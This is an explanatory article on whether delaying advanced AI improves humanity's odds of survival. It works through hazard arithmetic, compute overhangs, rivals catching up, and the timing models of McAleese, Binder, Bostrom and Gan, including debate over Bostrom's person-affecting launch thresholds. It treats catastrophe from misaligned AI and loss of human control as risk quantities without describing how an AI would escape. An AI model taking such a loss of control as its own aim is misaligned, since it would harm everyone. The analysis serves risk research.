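# Whether longer AI timelines improve the odds of survival: delay, compute overhangs and catch-up by rivals

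## What counts as longer timelines and better survival odds

An AI timeline is the length of time until artificial intelligence reaches a stated level of capability. For some authors, that level is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do roughly the range of intellectual work that people do. Others mean superintelligence, which would far outdo the best human minds in practically every field. For more than a decade, researchers who worry about existential catastrophe (human extinction, or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects) have argued over whether longer timelines would make such a catastrophe less likely. The question matters because companies and governments can lengthen timelines, for example by halting research or restricting the supply of chips.

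In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the proposal's six authors, said in an interview for Axios' *First look* (2026) that a delay would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems that superintelligence brings. The main one is alignment, which means getting a system more capable than its makers to do what they intend.

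Yet some people who also take the danger seriously have argued that shorter timelines are safer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in the company's 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* that he and many colleagues thought the safest combination was short timelines with a slow takeoff, meaning a slow climb from the first AGI to much more powerful successors (the passage is quoted in full in a forum discussion, *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*). He also expected that developers would need to slow down together at critical junctures. Altman and Kokotajlo both want progress to be slow at some stage, and much of their disagreement is about which stage.

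### Arrival date, speed and who arrives first

Talk of "longer timelines" conflates three things: when dangerous AI arrives, how fast AI is progressing around that time, and which company or country gets there first. The speed of progress determines how long people have to study nearly dangerous systems before they face dangerous ones. Whoever gets there first makes the decisions that matter most. A delay can change all three, and the changes don't always move the odds of survival in the same direction.

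Suppose that AI able to automate the coding in AI research would appear in January 2029, and AI that surpasses top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks in January 2031. The takeoff period between them is 24 months. Now suppose that a halt delays the first date to January 2031, but chips pile up in the meantime, so progress afterwards is faster and the second date falls in January 2032. The stronger AI arrives a year later, but the takeoff period shrinks to 12 months. Whether anyone is safer depends on how much a month of preparation is worth before takeoff and during it, which the arrival date alone doesn't show. If a rival kept working through the halt, a different developer may also be in charge in 2032.

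One commenter on Altman's essay said a "ten-year timeline" can mean that researchers work steadily and need ten years, or that they stop for ten years and then build the system almost at once. The date is the same, but steady work gives safety researchers a decade of increasingly strong models to study, while a pause means they spend the decade studying the models they already have.

AGI can also arrive before it is deployed. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), divides the wait into the time until AGI is technically ready to deploy and any deliberate pause between that point and deployment. A developer who holds back a finished system doesn't change when the capability arrives, but does postpone much of the danger and all of the benefit that come from using it widely.

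### Four kinds of delay

How a delay affects speed and rivals depends largely on computing power, or compute. Training compute is the total calculation used to build a model. Algorithmic efficiency is the capability developers get from a given amount of compute, and it rises as they find better methods. Inference is running a finished model, and each running copy needs its own compute. A compute overhang is computing power that frontier AI does not yet use but that developers could put to use quickly once some limit lifts. Writers use the term loosely, and several commenters on Altman's essay had to work out which sense he intended.

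A delay is any postponement of the arrival of advanced AI, whatever the cause, while a pause is a deliberate halt to capability research. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* counts several things as slowing: a general loss of speed, as when funding falls; a shift of people and money away from the riskiest work; and a stop to some categories of work. For survival odds, it is more useful to sort delays by how they affect unused compute and the ranking of competitors than by how they affect the research, as that list does.

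| Kind of delay | Effect on unused compute | Effect on rivals |
|---|---|---|
| One leader pauses | Little builds up worldwide, because rivals use the new chips, though the leader may gather a stock of its own | Followers close the gap |
| Rivals pause together | Compute builds up for as long as chip factories keep running | The parties keep their places if all comply, while developers outside the agreement close the gap |
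| Governments limit chip production | Little builds up, because factories never make the chips | A worldwide limit slows everyone; a limit on one country's supply slows mainly that country |
| Progress slows by itself | Small if investment has dried up, large if ideas run short while factories keep running | Followers tend to draw nearer to a leader that has hit an obstacle |

The details of a measure can change which row describes its effects. *Slowing AI*, a series of forum posts on the side effects of slowing, gives the example of a temporary ban on training runs above 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The ban would formally apply to everyone but constrain only the developers large enough to attempt such runs, so the rest would catch up. More expensive compute would slow all developers by roughly the same amount. Keeping ideas from spreading would mostly slow the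 followers, so it can postpone their arrival without the leader losing its position.

One way a pause might backfire, according to Bostrom, is by exempting national security work and so pushing AI development from civilian companies into the military. Such a pause might still delay advanced AI, but it would also change who builds it first, and perhaps what kind of system they build.

Actual proposals mix these kinds. The AI Futures Project wants slower research, more openness from AI developers, and power spread over more companies and countries. Slower research changes the date and probably the speed. Spreading power is meant to change the order of arrival, or at least narrow the gaps. Readers therefore learn rather little about how the plan would affect survival odds from a single date such as "until 2040".

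### From monthly danger to survival odds

Survival odds are the probability that no existential catastrophe, from AI or anything else, occurs during the transition to very capable AI. The transition may last years and the danger may differ from month to month, so calculating the odds requires a way to add up the danger over time.

Survival odds are usually calculated from the hazard, which is the chance of catastrophe in a given month if none has happened yet. Suppose the hazard is 1 percent a month for a year. Adding the twelve months gives a cumulative hazard, H, of 0.12. The probability of catastrophe over the year is 1 − e^(−H), or about 11 percent. It is slightly below 12 percent because each month's hazard applies only if no catastrophe has happened in an earlier month. The odds of surviving the year are therefore about 89 percent.

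Hazards, unlike probabilities, add up across periods. Two years at 1 percent a month give a cumulative hazard of 0.24 and a probability of about 21 percent. Two years at half a percent a month give 0.12 and about 11 percent, the same as one year at the higher rate. A delay that doubles the length of a dangerous period therefore improves the odds of survival only if it more than halves the average monthly hazard in that period.

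### State risk and step risk

Not all danger accumulates month by month. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes state risk, which comes from remaining in a vulnerable condition, from step risk, which comes from moving to a new one. (Toby Ord's *The Precipice* uses the name "transition risk" for the latter, as *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* points out.)

Bostrom's newer paper illustrates both state risk and step risk with a patient who has severe heart disease. Without an operation, the patient faces a state risk, a small daily chance of a fatal heart attack that accumulates over time. Bypass surgery is a step risk because the patient takes a much larger risk all at once, on the operating table. If the operation succeeds, the patient can expect to live many more years.

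An example of a state risk in AI is a period when people can use existing systems to help make biological weapons while defences remain weak. Each month this continues gives someone another chance to succeed. The launch of the first superintelligence is the usual example of a step risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) describes it as a spike, in which total risk climbs steeply at the launch and then probably stops rising, either because the catastrophe has happened or because a well-aligned superintelligence can prevent other catastrophes.

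Postponing a step does not by itself make it safer. *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds no general presumption for or against postponing one. A surgery, for example, becomes safer only if surgeons learn something while the patient waits. In AI, safety knowledge has to grow during the delay. Safety knowledge here means the accumulated results of safety research, measured by how much they lower later hazard. State risks keep accumulating in the meantime, so a delay trades more state risk for (one hopes) less step risk.

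One calculation can cover both kinds of risk. If the world faces a 1 percent risk of catastrophe each month for a year and then takes a step with a 10 percent risk, it has about an 89 percent chance of surviving the year and a 90 percent chance of surviving the step. Multiplying these gives about an 80 percent chance of surviving both.

The boundary between the two kinds of risk is less clear than their names suggest. Bostrom grants that superintelligence may arrive through a long series of advances and deployments rather than a single launch, and he expects the same trade-offs to apply. That seems right for the structure of the argument, but a gradual arrival changes the numbers. If developers spend eighteen months running systems they only partly control, each month adds risk, and this part of the AI risk behaves like state risk. A longer takeoff therefore gives researchers more time with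 the systems they most need to study, but also gives those systems more time to do harm.

### Humanity's survival and the lives of people now alive

Some disagreements about timing come from measuring different outcomes, not from different AI forecasts. One measure is the odds that humanity as a whole survives, and another is the life expectancy of people alive today. The two can favour very different dates.

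Bostrom's 2026 paper uses the second measure and takes a person-affecting perspective, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. He assumes that they have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, medicine might hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or x is below about 97 percent. Even at a 90 percent risk of extinction, people could expect to live another 140 years on average. But the same launch would greatly reduce humanity's odds of survival, unless the risk of extinction without it were nearly as high.

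The gap comes from ordinary deaths, which Bostrom puts at about 170,000 a day. Nearly all of these deaths have no effect on whether humanity survives, but they count heavily against waiting when the measure is the life expectancy of people alive today. Suppose the risk at launch is 20 percent today and one year of safety work would cut it to 19 percent. If nothing else threatens humanity in that year, waiting raises survival odds from 80 to 81 percent. But if people have an average of 40 years left to live, roughly 2.5 percent of them die during the wait, and under Bostrom's assumptions expected remaining life falls from 1,120 years to about 1,107. So the same beliefs about AI favour waiting on one measure and launching on the other.

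*Superintelligence* had already made the general point that the person-affecting perspective favours speed, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of the book. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, took Bostrom's 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he called abhorrent in present circumstances. But Bostrom's note introducing the forum version says that he set aside the question of what timing would minimise existential risk. In a reply to critics, he added that he would not endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered, though it might be part of a more plausible view. The paper therefore does not argue that an early launch improves humanity's odds.

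### The order of judgment

A delay improves the odds of survival if the total risk over the whole period is lower with the delay than without it. The extra time allows safety work that may lower the later risk from AI, but other dangers can build up in the meantime. The timing of the delay matters because researchers may learn more from a month with nearly finished systems than from a month several years earlier. A compute overhang can speed up progress after the delay and cancel some of the time gained. Rivals can also catch up, so a leader's restraint postpones advanced AI only until a follower overtakes it.

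## Weighing a year of safety work against a year of other risks

One way to judge a year's delay is to compare how much a year of safety research would lower the risk from superintelligence with how much risk the year would add from everything else. Stephen McAleese made this comparison in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* He put the risk from superintelligence at 50 percent if someone had built it in 2022, and guessed that each year of alignment research would lower that risk by about 1 percentage point. At that pace, the research would take about 50 years to finish.

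McAleese's 50 percent estimate lies between two reference points. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* gives a 10 percent chance that unaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe this century, which already accounts for a serious effort on safety. With no alignment work at all, McAleese thought the risk could be 90 percent or higher. His figure of 1 percentage point a year also balances opposing effects. Research may slow once the easier problems are solved, but it may also speed up as more researchers join and the models they study become more like the first superintelligence. McAleese guessed that these effects would combine to produce a roughly constant rate of progress.

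McAleese again used Ord's estimates for the other risks. Over a century, they are 1 in 10,000 for natural catastrophes such as asteroid strikes, 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage. These state risks add up to about 0.003 percent a year, so a year's delay would remove about 300 times as much risk as it added. McAleese said his guesses only had to be right to within a factor of ten, and that is true for this comparison. If alignment research lowered AI risk by only 0.1 percentage points a year, a year's delay would still remove about 30 times as much risk as it added.

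### Risks from other technologies

The comparison is closer once it includes step risks from other new technologies. Ord puts the risk this century at 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for unforeseen man-made dangers, and 1 in 50 for other man-made dangers. If these risks are independent, they total about 8 percent, close to his estimate for AI. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* treats them as the strongest argument for accelerating AI, because an aligned superintelligence that came first could help humanity through the other dangerous steps. If it came last, humanity would have to get through those steps without its help and then face the AI risk as well.

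On McAleese's numbers, the risk from other catastrophes is 8 percent a century, or about 0.08 percent a year if spread evenly. A year of safety work lowers AI risk by one percentage point, about 12 times as much. The margin is wider still, because a pandemic that ends civilisation lowers the odds of survival only if humanity would otherwise have survived the launch of superintelligence. While AI risk is 50 percent, a 0.08 percent chance of another catastrophe lowers those odds by 0.04 points, so the gain from the first year of delay is about 25 times the loss.

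Anyone arguing for acceleration therefore has to assume something quite different from these numbers, for example that the other dangers are much larger in the near future than the century's average suggests. McAleese's rule is that AI should accelerate if each extra year without superintelligence adds more than about 1 percent to existential risk. Allowing for the overlap with AI risk, the threshold is about 2 percent a year when AI risk is 50 percent, and it falls towards 1 percent as AI risk approaches zero. At 2 percent a year, the other dangers would reach their 8 percent total for the century in just over four years.

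The other possibility is that safety research achieves very little. The first year's delay would do more harm than good only if a year of work took less than 0.04 points off the AI risk, and at that rate alignment would need more than a thousand years. The assumption isn't absurd, since some people think current alignment research is close to useless, but on McAleese's starting estimate they should also expect an early launch to go badly about half the time. His factor of ten leaves less margin here. If safety progress is a tenth of a point a year, the benefit of waiting is only about 2.5 times the added risk from waiting, and a moderately higher estimate of the danger from engineered pandemics would make waiting the worse choice.

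Spreading the risk evenly also ignores when it arrives. Suppose a new biotechnology arrives in year 10 and brings the entire 8 percent risk. Superintelligence built in year 9 carries a 41 percent risk, which leaves survival odds of 59 percent. If it is built in year 11, its risk is 39 percent, but humanity must also survive the biotechnology, so the odds fall to about 56 percent. They don't exceed 59 percent again until about year 15. So a short delay that runs past the arrival of a dangerous technology can be worse than no delay, even where a long delay would be much better.

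McAleese proposes addressing the ordering problem by slowing other dangerous technologies instead of hurrying AI. Bostrom calls this differential technological development, which means slowing technologies that raise existential risk and speeding up those that lower it. Slower work on dangerous pathogens, or faster work on vaccines, would reduce the danger of waiting for AI without giving alignment researchers less time.

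### When to stop waiting

Assuming that AI risk falls by the same amount each year is a poor way to decide how long a delay should last. If the risk falls by 1 percentage point a year and the hazard from everything else stays below 1 percent a year, the best delay is always the full 50 years. McAleese correctly argued that even uneven progress has an average rate, but whether to wait one more year depends on what that year would achieve. If researchers solve the easier problems first, they will achieve less in later years.

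A simple way to allow for this is to let each year remove a constant fraction of the AI risk that remains. Call the background hazard b (the yearly hazard from everything except superintelligence), the AI risk today p0, and the yearly rate at which it declines k. After a delay of t years, AI risk is p0·e^(−kt). To come through, humanity must survive the wait and then the launch, so its survival odds are:

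**S(t) = e^(−bt) × (1 − p0·e^(−kt))**

Write p for the AI risk at a given moment. A little more waiting lowers survival odds at the proportional rate b. It also lowers AI risk by kp a year, which raises the chance of a successful launch, 1 − p, at the proportional rate kp/(1 − p). Waiting improves the odds as long as kp/(1 − p) is greater than b. The two are equal, and survival odds are at their highest, when:

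**p = b/(k + b)**

It takes (1/k) × ln(p0(k + b)/b) years to reach that point. If the result is zero or negative, AI risk is already low enough that any delay lowers the odds of survival.

Suppose, as an illustration, that AI risk is 50 percent today and that each year it falls by 5 percent of the remaining risk. At the start, this is more than twice McAleese's rate, though progress slows as the risk shrinks. The best delay then depends on the background hazard as follows.

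| Background hazard per year | AI risk at which to launch | Best delay | Survival odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003% | 0.06% | about 135 years | 99.5% |
| 0.1% | 2% | about 65 years | 92% |
| 1% | 17% | about 22 years | 67% |
| 5% | 50% | none | 50% |

Nobody knows the background hazard to within a factor of ten, so the world could easily wait too long or not long enough. If the true figure is 0.1 percent but the world waits only 22 years, survival odds are about 82 percent instead of 92. If the true figure is 1 percent but the world waits 65 years, they are about 51 percent instead of 67, hardly better than launching at once. In this example, underestimating the hazard and waiting too long lowers the odds more than overestimating it does.

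The background hazard matters much less for the delays that people usually propose. A five-year delay raises survival odds from 50 percent to about 61 percent if the hazard is 0.1 percent a year, and to about 58 percent if it is 1 percent. Someone who is very unsure about pandemics and nuclear war can still conclude that the first few years of delay are worth having, provided that safety research makes roughly this much progress.

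### Binder's rule

Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), which Bostrom credits in a footnote, presents a model of this kind. Binder's rule is to launch when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard, b. "Safety" here has to mean the probability that the launch succeeds, 1 − p. Its proportional rate of improvement is kp/(1 − p), so the rule is the same as the one above. Reading the rule as a comparison of b with k, the rate at which the risk declines, would give no launch date, because k is constant in the example.

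In Binder's example, AI risk falls by 10 percent a year and the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year, so the best time to launch is when AI risk is about 1 percent. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. The model also implies that if the background hazard never falls below some minimum above zero, it is always right to launch eventually, however dangerous the system, because waiting forever means certain extinction.

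The rule is more worrying when a single government applies it. A government that fears destruction in a nuclear war may count its own fall as heavily as the end of humanity. If it estimates that danger at 1 percent a year, it would launch at an AI risk of about 9 percent, even though the best launch point for humanity is still a risk of 1 percent. Binder concluded that publishing a safety technique could therefore increase existential risk by making a launch attractive to a government that would otherwise have waited.

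That conclusion needs a further assumption. Suppose a new technique cuts AI risk from 12 percent to 8, and the government launches. Without the technique, ordinary progress would have cut the risk to 9 percent in about three years, and the same government would have launched then, at slightly worse odds. Publishing the technique does harm only if something would have stopped the launch during those three years, such as an agreement between governments or a more patient developer getting there first.

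### Counting the life-years of people now alive

Bostrom's 2026 paper uses similar mathematics to maximise the life expectancy of people now alive rather than humanity's odds of survival. In its model, the highest acceptable risk for launching superintelligence now rather than never is 97 percent if superintelligence would give people 1,400 years of life. That falls to 33 percent if it would give them 60 years, or 67 percent if those 60 years were also twice as good as life today.

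His timing model asks how long to wait. People with an average of 40 years left die at a rate of about 2.5 percent a year, and after a successful launch the rate drops to about 0.07 percent. Life expectancy is highest if the launch comes when AI risk has fallen to:

**p = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r)**

Here m0 is the death rate before the launch, m1 is the death rate after it, and r is the rate at which AI risk declines. This is nearly the same as the survival rule, with ordinary mortality in place of the background hazard. That substitution is the main reason the delays in Bostrom's paper are much shorter. With each year of waiting, present people lose about 2.5 percent of what they could gain, while humanity as a whole may lose only about 0.1 percent.

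If AI risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, Bostrom's formula gives a delay of just under nine years, by which time the risk has fallen to 32 percent. With a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year, humanity's odds of survival if AI is launched then are about 67 percent. Waiting the full 65 years would raise them to 92 percent, but most people alive today would die before the launch.

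### Why very fast and very slow progress both favour an early launch

These are some of the best delays that Bostrom calculated, for different starting risks and different rates of safety progress.

| Yearly fall in AI risk | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
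| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 99% | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years |

If the starting risk is 50 percent and safety work removes only 1 percent of the risk each year, waiting a year lowers it to 49.5 percent. The chance of success rises from 50 to 50.5 percent, a relative gain of 1 percent, but 2.5 percent of people die in the meantime. Waiting leaves people worse off, and the tradeoff doesn't improve in later years. If safety work instead removes 10 percent of the risk each year, the first year lowers the risk to 45 percent and raises the chance of success by a tenth, which far outweighs the deaths on this measure.

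If safety work cuts the risk by 99 percent a year, the risk is down to half a percent after twelve months. Another year could remove at most that half a percent, so it isn't worth waiting for. The longest delays therefore occur when the starting risk is high and progress is slow enough to take many years but fast enough to make each year worth the wait. In the extreme case, where the risk is 99 percent and safety never improves, the best choice is never to launch.

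The same pattern holds for humanity's survival odds, but slow progress on safety is a much weaker reason to launch early here. If the AI risk starts at 50 percent and the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year, waiting improves the odds unless safety work removes less than 0.1 percent of the AI risk each year.

### How firm Bostrom's delays are

Some of Bostrom's estimates of the best delay change considerably with his assumptions. At a starting risk of 50 percent and progress of 10 percent a year, the best delay is 9.4 years. Discounting future years of life by 3 percent annually raises it to 11.3 years, because the centuries after a successful launch then count for less. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the best delay falls to 6.7 years. If, in addition, an extra decade means less to someone who already expects to live a thousand years than to someone who expects thirty,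 it rises to 8.4 years.

These changes are modest. At 1 percent progress a year, however, the same sequence goes from an immediate launch to a wait of 29 years, back to an immediate launch, and then to a wait of 4.4 years. When progress is slow, the gain and loss from each year of waiting are so close that small changes in values determine how long to wait.

People of different ages would also choose different dates for launching AGI. Using Bostrom's formula with a 50 percent risk and 10 percent progress a year, someone with about 10 years left to live would do best to wait four months, and someone with 60 years left nearly 13 years. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from an early launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst off shortens the best delay for society as a whole. A medical breakthrough that arrived without AGI would lengthen it.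 Bostrom says that if people became confident that the rate of ageing would soon fall by 90 percent, it might make sense to wait 50 years.

Nobody will know the true risk, so Bostrom also replaced the fixed date with a series of tests. In this version, the AI risk when AGI first becomes available is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent. Developers run a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and a system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with an 80 percent risk fails four times in five, but the tests barely distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one.

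The best plan is then a policy of launching sooner if the system keeps passing its tests and later if it keeps failing them. This seems more useful than any of the fixed numbers for someone judging a real delay, but it only helps if the people in charge would hold back a system that fails.

### Criticisms and replies

A commenter on the forum version of Bostrom's paper rebuilt the timing model in code and reported an error in the published table of delays. For a starting risk of 95 percent and progress of 1 percent a year, the table lists 14.3 years, which is the figure for the neighbouring column, 80 percent. The commenter got about 31.4 years, and Bostrom's formula confirms the correction. The table's general pattern doesn't change.

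The same commenter then asked what would happen if people cared a little about future generations. With a starting risk of 20 percent and safety progress of 10 percent a year, the best delay for present people is eight months, which gives them a life expectancy of 1,120 years. If they gave up a tenth of that, leaving 1,008 years, they could wait 11 years. By then the AI risk would be about 6 percent instead of nearly 19. In every case in Bostrom's table, giving up a tenth allowed at least four more years of waiting, although the sacrifice achieves nothing where safety makes no progress. Giving up half allowed at least 28 years.

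This seems the most informative criticism, because it keeps all but one of Bostrom's assumptions. The case for an early launch depends on giving future generations no weight, or almost none. The model already excludes parents who would accept a somewhat shorter expected life so that their grandchildren can have children.

Other commenters objected to the person-affecting perspective itself. One wrote that earlier generations who followed it would have had to gamble everything on tenuous chances of immortality. Bostrom replied that governments care more about their present citizens than about people who might exist in the distant future. He added that the impersonal view, whose consequences he had worked out in earlier papers, is even further from how governments decide. The critic answered that giving future people less weight is very different from being indifferent to human extinction.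 The critic seems right, but this is an objection to using the model as a guide to policy, and Bostrom says in the paper that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

The commenter who found the error also pointed out that the go/no-go model counts a 97 percent chance of killing everyone as equal in value to certainly killing 97 percent of people. Most people would find the second option monstrous, but anyone who cares about the future should prefer it to the first, since survivors could rebuild. Bostrom replied that he never meant to call a 97 percent risk acceptable. The threshold shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, under assumptions that omit many other considerations. He added that choosing people to kill may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the expected number of deaths is the same.

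Another objection was that Bostrom had chosen the 1,400-year lifespan arbitrarily, and that a lifespan of a million years would make an immediate launch best in all but extreme cases. He agreed that the choice was somewhat arbitrary but said the second claim was false of his fuller models. It is also false of the simple model, in which, with a 50 percent risk and 10 percent progress a year, an unlimited lifespan shortens the best delay only from 9.4 years to 9.1. However long people could live afterward, they must live until the launch and survive it to benefit, so a delay that improves their chances of doing both is still worthwhile.

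One commenter asked whether the launch might never come, because a best delay of three years today could still be three years when recalculated next year for the people then alive. The recalculated delay would be two years, because AI risk would have fallen in the meantime. Bostrom does worry about endless postponement, but for psychological and political reasons. People may always feel that today is too soon, or each new group of decision-makers may be young and healthy enough to prefer waiting.

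Several critics thought the paper neglected other ways to extend life, such as ordinary medical research or cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them). Bostrom agreed that progress in either would lengthen the best delay, but noted that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics and that longevity medicine has advanced slowly. The paper calculates how a sharp fall in mortality would change the best delays, but doesn't estimate how likely such a fall is. For a reader who expects one within a few decades, most of the delays given above are too short.

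### What the timing models leave out

The survival formula and Bostrom's basic model both assume that safety progress is steady and that AI risk changes only through safety work. Bostrom relaxes the first assumption in later versions of his model, and his advice to move quickly to AGI and pause just before full deployment depends on that change. If a compute overhang builds up during a delay, each year of waiting may lower AI risk by less than k implies, and could even raise it.

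They also give one decision-maker control of the launch date. With several developers, a planned delay of 22 or 65 years lasts only until one of them is able to launch and willing to accept the risk at that point.

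## When during AI development a delay is worth most

If safety research lowers AI risk at a steady rate, a year of delay reduces the risk by the same amount whenever it comes. But the research may be more useful at some stages than others, so a government or company that can delay only once has to choose when. Early on, researchers can't yet study the dangerous systems, though there is more time to use what they learn. Later they can study systems much closer to the dangerous ones, but those systems are already running and able to do harm.

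### Gan's model of the takeoff period

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modelled this choice in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). His model follows a single AI company through the takeoff period, from automated coding to AI that surpasses top experts.

Capability, F, rises from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. The company's compute, K, doubles every six months. A share x of it goes to capability research, a share s to safety research, and the rest to serving customers. At full speed, meaning with no regulation, the shares are 50, 5 and 45 percent. Capability then grows at the rate:

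**φ(F) × √(xK)**

Research speed grows with the square root of research compute, so four times as much compute only doubles the speed. The productivity of research, φ(F), rises tenfold over the 18 months because stronger models are better at doing research. Compute growth multiplies the speed by about another 2.8, so research ends up 28 times as fast as it began. The company spends 15 months on the lower half of the capability range and three months on the upper half.

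Safety knowledge, S, accumulates at the same time. In Gan's scenario, half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute, since a company learns from studying the models it has deployed. The other half grows with the square root of the share of compute spent on safety. Moving all the capability-research compute into safety raises that share elevenfold, from 5 to 55 percent, but makes learning only 2.16 times as fast.

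The hazard in any month is:

**(h(F) + k(F) × speed) × e^(−S)**

The state hazard, h(F), is the monthly risk from having a model of capability F, and the step hazard, k(F), is the risk from each unit of capability gained. Safety knowledge, S, reduces both in the same proportion, and adding 0.69 to S halves all later hazard. During a pause, capability isn't rising, so only the state hazard continues.

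At full speed, the takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, which here means an irreversible loss of human control over AI. That probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386, three quarters of which falls in the last three months.

### Where the numbers come from

These figures are judgments, not estimates from data. Gan took them from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of proposals that the group calls tentative. The group wrote them in response to an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. According to Gan, the example includes the 18-month and 75 percent figures, along with a system of independent risk assessment that would cut the probability of catastrophe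 to about 40 percent.

The model also requires a rate at which safety research reduces danger, which nobody has measured. Gan treated the risk-assessment system as a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, with safety research at its usual 5 percent share and compute held constant. He then chose the rate that would make this pause cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent. At that rate, a month of ordinary safety work removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard.

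The fall from 75 to 40 percent is therefore an assumption of the model, not evidence of what a year's pause would achieve. If safety research were half as productive as assumed, the same pause would leave a risk of about 57 percent.

Many people would also assume a much lower starting risk. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. If the full-speed risk were 25 percent and safety work were as productive as in the scenario, a year's pause would cut the risk to about 10 percent. The best time to pause would be the same, because a lower starting risk reduces the danger of waiting and the danger still to come by the same proportion. The starting risk therefore affects the model's estimate of how much a pause achieves more than its estimate of when to pause.

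### The value of a month

Gan values a month's pause by the cumulative hazard it saves:

**value of a month = m × A − w**

Here m is the safety knowledge gained in the month, A is the hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard of pausing at the current model. The formula assumes that the company then resumes the same path at the same pace, although growing compute could let it go faster.

At the start of takeoff, m is 0.086 and A is 1.386, so a month's research saves about 0.119. Standing still loses only 0.002 because the first model isn't very dangerous, so the net value is 0.117. The same calculation gives these values at later dates.

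| Month of takeoff | Hazard saved by a month of research | Hazard added by standing still | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| 6 | 0.116 | 0.005 | 0.111 |
| 12 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
| 15 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| 16 | 0.079 | 0.088 | −0.009 |
| 17 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

The value of a one-month pause falls slowly for a year, then drops sharply and turns negative at month 15.9. About two thirds of the danger is still ahead at that point, but a pause no longer helps because the current model is already so dangerous that a month's pause adds as much hazard as a month of safety research removes.

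The date when a pause's value turns negative changes little with how much safety work the company does during the pause. If the company moves its capability-research compute into safety, a one-month pause at the start is worth more than twice as much (0.255), but the value still turns negative at month 16.7. If it gives all its compute to customers, it learns at half the usual rate and the value turns negative at month 14.8.

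Longer pauses also help less the later they start. If the company stops capability research for 12 months, moves that compute into safety, and then resumes its old path, the risk of catastrophe is 15 percent when the pause begins at the start of takeoff. The risk is 19 percent if the pause begins at month 6, about 31 percent at month 12, and about 50 percent at month 15. At month 17 it is about 81 percent, which is worse than not pausing at all.

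"Early" in this model means just after AI has automated coding. The model doesn't cover pauses before takeoff, such as one starting now. If safety research were equally productive during an earlier pause, and everything researchers learned still applied to later models, the formula would give almost the same value, about 0.119 a month, however early it came. People who favour a later pause reject those two conditions.

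### The case for waiting until stronger systems exist

Bostrom advises moving quickly to AGI, then pausing before deploying it widely, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." His reason is that safety researchers don't yet know the algorithms and architecture that AGI will use. They can develop theories and study weaker systems, but they can't yet test AGI itself.

In Bostrom's multiphase model, the rate of safety progress changes over time. Progress is moderate in Phase 1, before AGI exists. It then jumps, because researchers can probe the actual system, raise its capabilities slowly while watching for failures, and use it to help with their work. Bostrom calls this jump a "safety windfall". The fastest progress lasts weeks to months, and progress stays fast for perhaps another year. Researchers then run short of easy problems, so progress returns to roughly its Phase 1 rate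 for several years before becoming very slow. For a wide range of starting risks in the model, the best pause after AGI arrives lasts from a few months to a few years.

Bostrom, whose goal is to maximise the life expectancy of people now alive, finds that in many scenarios it is also best to shorten Phase 1, to reach the period of fast safety progress sooner. This conclusion changes if the goal is to maximise humanity's odds of survival.

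Suppose that AI risk is 50 percent today and falls by 5 percent a year until AGI arrives in five years, that the first year of work on the finished system would halve it, and that other dangers add 0.1 percent a year. Launching AGI as soon as it arrives gives survival odds of about 61 percent. If AGI arrives a year later, the odds are 63 percent. If it arrives on time and its developers pause for a year before launching it, the odds are 80 percent. But if developers could build AGI immediately and then pause for a year, the odds would be only 75 percent, because humanity would have lost five years of slower but useful safety work.

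The advice to be "slow to berth" therefore holds on either measure. The case for being "swift to harbor" depends mainly on counting ordinary deaths, so it gives little reason to hurry for the sake of humanity's survival.

The usual argument for hurrying now is that it makes it possible to go slowly later. People who share Sam Altman's preference for short timelines and a slow takeoff argue that a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it, because safety researchers can then experiment on very powerful systems and each generation of models can help them align the next. Governments also tend to regulate problems they have already seen, and the public gets time to adapt by using the systems. Defenders of this view accept that a long timeline followed by an equally slow takeoff would be safer still, but they doubt that it's possible, since competitors multiply and unused compute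 may accumulate in the meantime.

If a six-month pause now would shorten the takeoff by three months, it improves the odds of survival only if a month before takeoff is worth more than half as much as a month during it.

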